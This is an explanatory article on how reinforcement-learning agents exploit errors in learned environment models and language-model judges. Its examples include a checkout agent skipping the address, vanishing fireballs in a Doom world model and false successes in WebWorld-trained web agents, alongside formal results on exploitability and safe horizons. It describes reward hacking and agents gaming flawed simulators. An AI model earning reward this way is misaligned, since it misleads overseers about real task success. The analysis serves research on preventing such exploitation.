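# How Agents Exploit Errors in Learned Environment Models During Training, and How to Limit It

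## How a learned environment model works and how a policy exploits its errors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a website, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Training in the real environment is often slow, expensive or risky, so since about 1990 researchers have also trained agents inside learned environment models, which are programs that learn from recorded experience to predict what the environment would do after each action. An environment model used in place of the real environment during training is called a simulator.

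Learned environment models contain errors, and training can teach an agent to earn reward from them. This is called model exploitation, and the gains disappear in the real environment. Researchers in robotics and game playing have known about the problem for decades. It now also matters for web agents (language models that operate websites for a user), because several groups have begun to train them on pages that another language model generates.

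### States, actions and rewards in a web task

Suppose an agent has to order a pair of shoes from an online shop and have them sent to a given address. The state is the shop's situation at one moment, including the page on the screen, the contents of the basket, the text in each form field, and things the page does not show, such as stock levels. An action is one step the agent can take, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. On a real website, the server and browser code determines those probabilities.

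The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a web agent it is usually a language model that reads the goal, the current page and the earlier steps and writes the next action. Running the policy from the first page to the last produces a rollout, a sequence of actions and the pages that followed them. Each step can carry a reward r, and the value of a policy π is the total reward to expect from it:

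J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over many rollouts, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. In web tasks the reward usually comes only at the end, 1 for a completed order and 0 for anything else. Without the discount, the value is then the success rate.

A policy's value depends on the transition model, so the same policy has one success rate in the real shop and another in a simulated shop. Training in a simulator raises the simulated rate, but the user cares only about the real one.

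### How a language model simulates a website

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University built a simulator of this kind. They did so because live websites load slowly, limit how often a program may visit, and often block automated visitors, and because some actions on them, such as making a purchase or submitting a form, are irreversible. WebWorld is a family of language models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to write the page that follows an action.

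WebWorld represents each page as text, mainly using the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's role (button, text box), its properties and an identifier. On the shoe shop's checkout page, the tree would list a text box for the street address with the property "required", and below it a button for placing the order. The tree leaves out styling and scripts. This saves a lot of text, but it also removes the code that rejects an order without an address, so the word "required" is the only remaining sign of that rule.

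The agent answers with one command from a list of 20, such as filling a text box or clicking a button, and names the element by its identifier. WebWorld then receives the session so far and writes the whole next page:

sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The simulator draws the next page from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction I and on every earlier page s and action a. No server or database stores the basket, so if the shoes are still in it three pages later, that is because the earlier text made such a page likely. Xiao and colleagues trained the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to give high probability to the pages that really followed each recorded action. Their training set holds 1.06 million items, but just over half of these are chat, question-answering and page-description data rather than browsing sessions.

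At the end a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the agent completed the task. In *WebWorld*, the judge receives the goal, the first page, the list of actions and the current page, and returns a verdict of success, failure or ongoing.

Developers can use the verdict to select training examples or to reward the agent directly. Xiao and colleagues kept 8,000 successful rollouts and trained agents to imitate them. Their 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a benchmark of working website copies, so practice on invented pages can teach skills that carry over. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, used reinforcement learning instead. A smaller agent practiced in the 14-billion-parameter WebWorld, taking up to 12 actions per task, and a judge scored each attempt 1 or 0. The agent tries each task several times, and training reinforces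 the attempts that score above the group's average and weakens the rest. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from that task. Hashmi and colleagues froze WebWorld so that all their comparisons used the same simulator, and they note that freezing it does not make its predictions correct.

### Where false rewards come from

A false reward is a success verdict for a rollout that would fail on the real site. It can start with a wrong page, a wrong verdict, or a state absent from the simulator's training data.

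A simulator can generate the wrong page in response to an agent's action. If the agent clicks the order button with the address field empty, a real shop returns the form with an error message, but the simulator might write a page that thanks the customer for the order. The judge then reads that page correctly and reports success. WebWorld tends to make this kind of error. Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation that it produces "overly optimistic outcomes" that suit the agent's action, and they warn that this may hinder the training of robust policies. A simulator can also make the opposite error, for instance by rejecting a valid order. Only favourable errors, which make an action look more successful than it is, give the agent a false reward.

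A **wrong verdict** occurs when the page is right but the judge misreads it, for example by passing an order for the wrong shoe size. In *Weblica* (2026), a set of training environments for web agents, a GPT-4o judge agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. For *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, expert annotators rechecked verdicts on 500 tasks and agreed with one voting-based judge in only 76.6% of cases, and the researchers built on a different judge. An agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. If nearly all of the 12% in *Weblica* were successes that the judge had missed, training would be slower and little else would go wrong, but if they were failures that the judge had passed, an agent could learn to produce more of them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the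 reliability of judges under sustained training pressure as an open problem in the field.

Gaining reward from a flawed verdict is reward hacking, and gaining it from a flawed simulated page is model exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, makes the same distinction between agents that game an imprecise objective and agents that pursue a sound objective through a defect in the environment. For a web agent, a simple way to tell which has happened is to have someone read the simulated pages without seeing the verdict. If that person also concludes that the order went through, the fault is in the pages, and a better judge won't fix it.

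When a simulator reaches a state its training data don't cover, it still writes a fluent page, which is usually wrong. These gaps can be found by checking the data before training starts. WebWorld, for example, has little data on the last steps of an online order. Three of the four prompts that steered its exploring agents forbade payments, and one of those three also forbade submitting forms, registering and logging in. From a large set of task-directed sessions, WebWorld kept only the successful ones. It also deleted every recorded step in which an action changed nothing visible, because many of those came from slow networks or failed page loads. This filter also removes clicks on an order button that fail because a field is empty, if the site's warning does not reach the accessibility tree. Each choice had a good reason, but together they leave a model that has seen many forms being filled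 in and few being rejected.

### Why training finds the errors

Developers usually test a simulator by measuring how often it correctly predicts the next page in recorded sessions it was not trained on. This measure is an average over the recorded situations. If one recorded step in 10,000 is an attempt to submit a form with a required field empty, a simulator that gets every such step wrong and everything else right still scores 99.99%.

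During reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which pages it sees, rather than the recorded data. Training shifts those actions toward whatever earned reward. If an error that affects one recorded step in 10,000 leads to reward, it can end up in every rollout.

The checkout task shows this in numbers, which are invented for the purpose. A careful policy fills in every field and succeeds 80% of the time, in the simulator and in reality alike; in the other 20% it types something into the wrong box or picks the wrong size. A hurried policy skips the address. It has fewer steps in which to slip, and the simulator nearly always confirms the order, so it succeeds 95% of the time there. In the real shop it succeeds 10% of the time, when the customer happens to have a saved address. Let p be the share of rollouts in which the agent takes the hurried course:

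| Share of hurried rollouts (p) | Success in the simulator | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 17% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% |

The simulated rate is 0.80 + 0.15p and the real rate is 0.80 − 0.70p. Training uses only the simulated rate, which rises with p, so the policy is never penalized for increasing p. A developer who watches only the simulated rate sees it improve steadily from 80% to 95%.

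The policy shifts toward the hurried course slowly at first, then faster. In a standard setup, where the policy turns an internal score for each course of action into a probability, the push toward the hurried course is proportional to 0.15 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing it. At p = 1% the push is tiny and the real success rate is still 79.3%, so an early check in the real shop would have found almost nothing wrong. The push is strongest at p = 50%, by which point the real rate has fallen to 45%. Comparing the simulator with the real shop under the original careful policy would have shown a perfect match, because the simulator is accurate everywhere that policy goes.

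A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even if the simulator is unbiased, though bias makes the problem worse. Suppose there are ten ways of doing a task, each with a true success rate of 70%, and the simulator independently misjudges each by 10 points, up or down with equal chance. Its expected error is zero, but the best-scoring way will show 80% unless all ten errors are downward, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Training selects the best scorer, so it almost always selects an overestimate. Underestimates can also do harm by steering the policy away from good behaviour, but once the policy avoids that behaviour, those errors no longer affect its score.

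Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, encountered this problem when training simulated robots to swim, hop and run. They argue that supervised learning can be expected to produce a model that is accurate only in situations like those in its data, whereas policy optimisation steers toward situations where data are scarce and the model is wrong. Standard protections against overfitting were not enough. They tried stopping training when the policy no longer improved from a separate set of starting states, but this helped only partly because they measured improvement with the same learned model, which repeated its errors.

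Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, fitted a model to data from one policy, continued training the policy without refitting the model, and measured the model's error on each later version of the policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but it grew more slowly when the model had been fitted to more data. A larger dataset therefore gives some protection even for behaviour it does not contain.

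### The Doom experiment

In the best-known demonstration, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom without access to the game during training. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

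Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in Doom. They trained one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. The second network also predicted whether the player was about to die. By feeding its predictions back in as input, they could simulate the game without running Doom. They then searched for a good policy inside this simulation. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, and the search method tried many variations of them and moved toward those that kept the player alive longest.

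In early runs the search found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could move in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in Doom. The learned game allowed this because the network had only approximated the rules, and the search had found positions unlike any in the recording, where the approximation was inaccurate. Ha and Schmidhuber also say the policy could exploit the learned game because it could read the predicting network's internal memory, which was like reading the game engine's private data. A web agent that sees only the simulator's pages lacks that access, but the exploit in the checkout example doesn't require it.

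The predicting network did not commit to a single future. It produced a range of possible next moments and drew one at random, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely the draws spread. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then played each one in the real game. The ± figures give the spread between attempts:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
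|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was almost perfect in the learned game but worse than random play in the real one. The cause differs slightly from that of the vanishing fireballs. With so little randomness, the network never sampled the less likely outcome in which a monster shoots, so no fireballs appeared whatever the player did. Any policy would have scored close to 2,100, so the search had no way to tell good policies from bad ones.

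More randomness brought the monsters back and made the remaining errors harder to exploit, since a trick that worked in one draw could fail in the next. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. The learned game had become harder because fireballs moved less predictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard and the real score dropped. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a tradeoff between realism and exploitability, and they treat it as something to tune. That tuning has to use the real scores in the right-hand column, because choosing by the score in the learned game would have selected 0.10, which had the lowest real score of the five.

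Language-model simulators also sample their output and have the same temperature setting, but it is unclear whether raising it would help a web agent. The Doom result comes from one short scene, simple enough that the network could learn most of what it needed from random play. In a web page, a random error may just as easily produce a false confirmation as remove one.

### How the term settled

Researchers worried about errors in learned models before they called the problem model exploitation. In a 1996 conference paper on learning to control physical systems, Schneider noted that planning with a learned model usually assumes the model is correct, that this assumption often fails early in learning, and that real machines have catastrophic states. Robotics researchers came to call the problem model bias. Kurutach and colleagues still used that name in 2018, although they also wrote of policies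 that "exploit" regions with little data. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of cheating the world model and of adversarial policies. In 2019 Janner and colleagues listed "model exploitation" among the known pitfalls that their method avoids, and that phrase remained in use.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent in a simulated maze that reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. The paper adds that a person asked which route is better may well choose the shorter one, so a judge who looks only at task success can reinforce the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, as the simulated maze does when it ranks the route through the wall above the longer route that works in the real maze.

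## How much model error a training run can tolerate

Even when model errors average out to zero, they inflate the score of the policy that training selects, as in the earlier example of ten equally good ways to do a task. The overestimate depends on the size of the errors and the number of competing policies.

### Choosing the best of many policies

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a web agent, and each completes 30% of tasks in reality. The developer estimates each version's success rate in a simulator. The estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The version with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 55% of the time, but its real rate is still 30%.

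The 55% comes from the average size of the largest of many random errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of three averages 0.85 standard errors above zero. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 2.25 for 50 draws and 3.04 for 500. For 100 draws it is about 2.5, or 25 points here. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

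A Bayesian correction pulls each estimate back toward what was plausible beforehand. Suppose the true rates of 100 agents are spread around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The true rates then have a variance of 25 and the errors a variance of 100, so on average only a fifth of an agent's apparent lead is real. The best-looking agent will show about 58% in the simulator but can be expected to achieve about 36%, a gain of 6 points over the average agent instead of the apparent 28.

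Running more simulated rollouts reduces sampling error but not the simulator's own error. At a true success rate of 30%, about 21 rollouts per agent give a standard error of 10 points, and 2,100 rollouts cut it to 1 point. But the estimate converges on the agent's success rate in the simulator, which may be 10 points too high for one agent and 2 points too low for another.

Reinforcement learning makes a similar choice at every update, when it reinforces the attempts that scored best. But these candidates aren't independent, because nearly identical policies share most of their errors, so the formula for 100 separate agents doesn't give the size of the overestimate.

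### When errors reverse a ranking

An error that affects every policy equally does no harm to selection. If a simulator adds 15 points to every agent's success rate, the best agent still comes out on top. Write J for a policy's real value, Ĵ for its value in the simulator, and b for the difference between them. For two policies A and B,

Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B) = J(A) − J(B) + [b(A) − b(B)]

Only the last bracketed term can change the order of the policies. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, using two simulated movement tasks, running and walking, with 45 policies for each. Their learned models ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly for running and 90% for walking.

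Learned robot simulators rank policies correctly only some of the time. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot policies in a learned video simulator and in the physics simulator it imitates. The learned simulator's scores were off by up to 7 points, but it still ranked all eight policies correctly. A second learned model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points and misordered several policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models generating each frame in only two steps ranked the robot policy Octo above its rival OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot.

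Such a reversal is what *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls exploitation. In symbols, the real site and the simulator form an exploitable pair, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that

J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines exploitability with a tolerance ε, which both gaps must exceed. In the checkout example, the careful policy beats the hurried one by 0.70 in the real shop and loses to it by 0.15 in the simulator, so the simulator is exploitable for any tolerance below 0.15.

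The smaller of the two gaps sets that number, so it does not measure the harm. If the simulator favoured the hurried policy by only one point, the example would count as exploitable only for tolerances below 0.01, but training would still push, more slowly, toward a policy that fails 90% of the time.

Two kinds of simulator can't be exploited in the defined sense. The first ranks every policy exactly as reality does, even if its values are wrong. For example, blending 30% random noise into the true transitions of a small test problem didn't change the ranking of the policies. The second gives every policy the same value, so an agent can't learn anything from it. The learned Doom game at its lowest temperature came close to this, since almost any policy survived.

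### Why almost every imperfect simulator contains a reversal

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that if the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, then any simulator that neither ranks all policies correctly nor values them all the same is exploitable.

The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy is a table of the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the entries. The gradient of J is the direction of adjustment that raises the real value fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ is the direction that raises the simulated value fastest. There are two cases at any given policy, depending on whether the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

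If the gradients of the simulated and real values don't point in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the simulated value and lowers the real one. Taking a small step in the direction of that change, and another in the opposite direction, produces a reversed pair of policies. The checkout example is the extreme case because the gradients are directly opposed, so every gain in the simulator is a loss in the real shop.

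The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every policy in some small region. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients point the same way throughout the region, they therefore do so at every policy, and the simulator ranks all policies correctly. This means that a simulator with a ranking error anywhere has one in every region, however small.

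This is why restricting training to good policies doesn't help. The policies within, say, 5 points of the best still form a region where a policy can change slightly in any direction, so the theorem applies to them too. The same holds for nearly deterministic policies.

How much the restriction helps or hurts depends on whether "good" is measured by real or simulated success rates. If a developer could restrict the agent to policies within 5 points of the best real success rate, no reversal inside that set could lower real success by more than 5 points, but this requires knowing the real rates. A developer who relies on simulated rates may do worse than with no restriction. In the checkout example, the policies within 1.5 points of the simulator's best are those that skip the address at least 90% of the time, and their real success rates run from 10% to 17%.

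The theorem doesn't cover a choice among a few saved agents, because it relies on varying agents continuously, which a finite list doesn't allow. The simulator may rank those agents perfectly, as in the *PrimeSim* test, or wrongly, and no one has found a simple condition on the simulator that determines which.

### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues proposed for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They fix the environment and compare the intended reward function with the one used in training. The pair is hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value.

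A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected number of times the policy visits that state and action. Changing the reward doesn't affect the visits, so the value is a linear function of the reward, and their proof relies on this. The proof doesn't extend to changes in the transition model, because those change the visits. The gradient proof covers both kinds of change and yields the result of Skalse and colleagues as a special case.

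Every case of exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose we count how often the careful and hurried policies take each action in each state of the real shop, and define a false reward as the hurried policy's count minus the careful policy's. The hurried policy scores higher under that reward in the real shop, with no simulator involved. A bad judge could therefore have produced the same preference as the bad simulator, and we can't tell from the scores alone which of the two needs repair.

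The converse is false because some rankings don't depend on transitions. Suppose the task is to report the price printed on a first page copied from the real site. An agent can read the price and answer without needing a simulated page, so simulator errors can't rank a wrong answer above a right one, though a faulty judge can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an abstract two-state example in which a policy that takes the rewarded action in both states outperforms one that takes it in neither, under every possible transition model.

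*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as cases where the optimised policy does worse by the true reward than the policy that training started from. This is closer to what a developer wants to know. An agent that goes from 10% to 40% in reality has gained from training, even if it scores 90% in the simulator. The checkout agent got worse, falling from 80% to 10%.

### How errors add up over a rollout

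Reversals almost always exist, but how large they can be depends on two quantities. One is the worst-case error δ. The error for a given state and action is the amount of probability the simulator puts on the wrong next states, compared with the real environment. If a shop always rejects an empty address and the simulator confirms the order 3% of the time, the error is 0.03. The worst-case error is the largest such number over all states and actions.

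The other is the effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. A discount γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward is at most h.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's simulated value can lie from its real one. With correct rewards, the original version reads

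|J − Ĵ| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

For long horizons this limit is far too loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1 it allows an error of 990, though no policy can have a return above 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the old proof, which assumes the simulator can misplace another δ of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Only probability that is still correctly placed can become misplaced, so after t steps the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ.

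Their corrected limit, again with correct rewards, works out to

|J − Ĵ| ≤ h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

In the example, the limit is 91 instead of 990. A constructed pair of environments reaches the limit exactly, so the limit can't be improved without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

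The overlap formula suits web tasks because a web agent usually earns a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Its simulated and real success rates can then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Over 12 actions, the maximum in Hashmi and colleagues' experiments, a worst-case error δ of 0.001 allows a difference of 1.2 percentage points, 0.01 allows 11 and 0.1 allows 72.

Lobel and Parr also show that if training finds the policy that is best in the simulator, that policy's real value falls short of the best achievable by at most twice the limit above. At an error of 0.01 over 12 actions, this shortfall is at most 23 points.

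### The safe horizon

If the simulator misjudges every policy by at most ε, it cannot rank policy A above policy B by more than ε when B is better by more than ε in the real environment. In such a reversal, the simulated and real gaps would add up to more than 2ε. But their sum equals the simulator's overestimate of A plus its underestimate of B, which is at most 2ε. In the checkout example, the gaps add up to 0.85, all of which comes from overestimating the hurried policy.

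Setting the limit of Lobel and Parr equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*:

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

At any effective horizon up to H, no reversal can be larger than ε, whichever policies training considers. With a tolerance of 1, the reward of a single perfect step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The table compares this value with the number of steps that the overlap formula allows for a task with one reward at the end and a tolerance of 10 points.

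| Worst-case error per step (δ) | Safe effective horizon, reward at every step, tolerance 1 | Steps allowed, one reward at the end, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,053 |

A simpler rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). A longer rollout has more steps at which the simulator can make a mistake, and each mistake can distort all later reward, so the total error grows roughly as δh². Doubling the horizon therefore requires a simulator four times as accurate. The rule is slightly stricter than the exact formula, allowing 10 steps instead of 11 at an error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 1.

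When the only reward comes at the end, a mistake can lose that reward only once, so the error grows roughly as δt. A simulator ten times as accurate then allows about ten times as many steps for the same error, compared with about three times as many under the square-root rule.

### What the numbers mean for a web simulator

Nobody can measure the worst-case error of a web simulator, because it is the maximum over every action on every page, including pages no one has recorded. Testing can only show that it is at least as large as the largest error found so far. If the simulator wrongly confirms nearly every order submitted without an address, its error at that step is close to 1, and the guaranteed safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 shrinks to about 2 steps, even if every other prediction is perfect.

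Taken literally, the formula gives almost any web simulator an error close to 1, because it compares exact pages. A real site answers most clicks with one particular page, and a simulator that words the page differently or lists other shoes has put almost all its probability on the wrong page, even if the difference is harmless. To get a meaningful number, a developer has to group pages by what matters for the task, such as whether the shop accepted the order. The guarantee then holds only if the grouping also separates pages that differ in anything that affects later pages, such as the contents of the basket.

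Developers can instead use an average error, which they can measure on recorded sessions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that uses this average. This version has an extra term for how far the current policy has moved from the one that produced the recordings, and that term grows as training goes on.

The mathematics also assumes a finite table of states in which a policy can set every entry freely. A language model can't do that, because the possible pages far outnumber its parameters, so it may be unable to change its policy in some directions. The local half of the gradient argument still applies. Wherever the gradients of the simulated and real scores with respect to the model's parameters point in different directions, some small change to the parameters will raise the simulated score and lower the real one. But the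 argument no longer guarantees that every imperfect simulator has a point where the gradients differ in this way.

The limits are pessimistic even where their assumptions hold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares them with the largest actual reversals in four small examples with a horizon of 10. Two examples had no reversal, despite model errors of 0.14 and 0.40. In the other two, the errors were 0.81 and 0.64 and the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, so the model with the smaller error had the larger reversal. The exact formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 in those two examples. The square-root rule allowed 81 and 64, which is no restriction because no policy can earn more than 10.

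Even when a reversal exists, training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they propose that a better measure would weight each reversal by how likely training is to reach it. A reversal exists if the simulated and real gradients differ at all, but a small training step along the simulated gradient lowers the real value only if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees.

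Suppose the agent can change how often it checks the shoe size and how often it fills in the address. Each extra percentage point of size checking raises the success rate by 0.30 points, both in the simulator and in reality. Each extra point of filling in the address lowers the success rate by 0.05 points in the simulator, because the step adds a chance to make a mistake, but raises it by 0.50 points in reality. Training in the simulator adds six points of size checking for every point of address filling it removes, so the real success rate rises at first. Once the agent always checks the size, further training only makes it fill in the address less often, and the real success rate starts to fall. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward similarly rose along with the training reward and then suddenly collapsed.

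A simulator may therefore rank a fixed set of agents correctly and still be unsuitable for training them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artifact. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing simulators under heavy optimisation because one that is good enough for ranking over short horizons can be unsafe for training.

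Ariq and Ahmad found that their learned models ranked the 45 policies for each task well. When they froze the models and optimised policies inside them, the real return fell, although the predicted return did not rise on average. This is thin evidence from only two tasks, but it means that a fall in real return does not prove exploitation, which would also have raised the predicted return.

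## What exploitation looks like in web agents trained in language-model simulators

A developer can recognise model exploitation by scoring the same agent in the simulator and in the real environment at several points during training. Hashmi and colleagues published both scores for a web agent and found many false successes, but most were present before training began.

### The same tasks in a simulator and a browser

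Hashmi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, as an agent inside the frozen WebWorld simulator. A second copy of the model wrote the training tasks, each with a goal and a starting page. This task writer received the highest reward for tasks that the agent completed about half the time, and none for tasks that it always or never completed. In each of three rounds, the task writer adapted to the current agent, and the agent then trained on new tasks. Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

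The test set is a separate group of 150 form-filling tasks. Each starting page contains the records and rules that determine the right answer. In some tasks the agent applies a rule to a record, for example to set the priority of a return. In others it must do arithmetic, look up one record from another, make corrections in a fixed order, or choose the cheapest item that meets every condition. Every form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that it must not click. Fifty of the tasks are close variants of eight others, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

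They tested the agent before training and after each round, running each task three times in WebWorld and three times in a real Chromium browser. In the browser, the agent started from the same page, converted to HTML, and saw the live page after each action. A program counted an attempt as a strict success only if the agent submitted the right values, left the protected fields alone, avoided the forbidden buttons and, where the task required it, reviewed the form before submitting.

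The table pairs each simulator attempt with a browser attempt on the same task. All figures are percentages of 450 pairs.

| Agent | Judged success in simulator | Strict success in browser | Success in both | Simulator only | Browser only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 51.8 | 2.4 | 22.7 |
| After round 1 | 78.0 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 47.1 | 0.9 | 21.1 |
| After round 2 | 77.1 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
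| After round 3 | 79.3 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 1.6 | 19.1 |

The success rate rose by 4.4 points in the simulator and 18.9 points in the browser, so the simulator greatly underestimated the improvement. Simulator-only successes fell from 51.8% to 36.4%. The share of simulated successes with a matching browser success rose from 31% for the untrained agent to 54% after the third round.

Much of the browser gain came from submitting the form more often. The untrained agent never submitted it in 16.2% of its browser attempts, compared with 2.0% for the final agent. Attempts that used all 12 actions fell from 96 to 13 out of 450. Training improved accuracy less. The share of attempts that submitted a form with a wrong value fell from 58.0% to 50.7%, and this remained the most common outcome.

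Differences between neighbouring rounds mean little. For example, the three evaluation runs after round 1 had 60, 35 and 48 strict successes out of 150. The overall gain is much larger than this spread, but all the results come from one training run, and another could have produced a better or worse agent.

### The errors behind the false successes

WebWorld accepted commands that the browser software rejected. The command to fill a text box takes only the box and the text, but the agent often added a third item, "press_enter", and WebWorld carried on as if the command were valid. The untrained agent made this mistake in 121 of its 450 browser attempts and the final agent in 58. Hashmi and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in the browser to rejected commands, but their breakdown suggests a smaller role, since at most 2.9% of attempts at any stage failed for that reason alone.

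WebWorld can also show a value in a field that the agent never filled in, the same kind of error as the invented order confirmation in the checkout example. Hashmi and colleagues list this as a limitation but don't say how often it happened.

The judge also made mistakes, especially with arithmetic. In one training task the correct total was 21,042, and the judge passed attempts that submitted 10,102 and 8,862. In another the correct total was 446.04, and the judge passed all six attempts, although each submitted a wrong total that appeared in the text it read. Hashmi and colleagues selected these cases, which show that such errors occur but not how common they are. The judge was also sometimes too strict. During this training it read only the first 1,500 characters of each page after the first, which cut off filled-in fields in some of the attempts it failed.

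The most suspicious results came from the 20 tasks in which the agent had to find the cheapest item that met every condition. Each of the four agents made 60 browser attempts at these tasks, and none achieved a strict success, yet the judge passed between 40.0% and 58.3% of their attempts in the simulator. The simplest explanation is that the agents picked the wrong items and the judge didn't notice. But with zero successes in 240 attempts, the check might instead require something the agents never produce, such as a price in a particular format. In that case, some of the judge's passes may have been reasonable. Finding out would require reading a sample of the submitted forms.

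Hashmi and colleagues had the same judge grade the browser attempts, which partly shows how much the judge contributed to the gap between simulator and browser. For the final agent, the judge passed 79.3% of attempts in the simulator and 49.8% in the browser, while the strict check passed 44.4% in the browser. The judge's leniency on real pages therefore explains only about 5 of the 35 points between its simulator pass rate and the strict browser pass rate. For the untrained agent, it explains about 6 of 49. The other 30 or 40 points arose because the judge passed far fewer attempts in the browser than in the simulator.

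Those remaining points can't all be attributed to WebWorld's pages. Hashmi and colleagues point out that the two settings also differed in how software interpreted the agent's commands, in the format of the pages the agent read, and in grading, and that their experiment does not separate these causes. An agent that practised on WebWorld's page format could do worse in the browser because the pages look different. A developer could measure this by replaying the exact sequence of actions from the simulator in the browser, with the same rules for interpreting commands, and comparing the final forms.

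### Leniency and learned exploitation

An agent has learned to exploit a simulator if training increases the share of its attempts that succeed only in the simulator. If favourable errors already help the untrained agent, and training doesn't make it benefit from them more often, the simulator is merely lenient, even if it is wrong about half of the agent's attempts. Telling the two apart requires a measurement from before training. After training, 36.4% of the agent's attempts succeeded only in the simulator, which could easily be mistaken for learned exploitation if measured alone, but the share before training was higher, at 51.8%.

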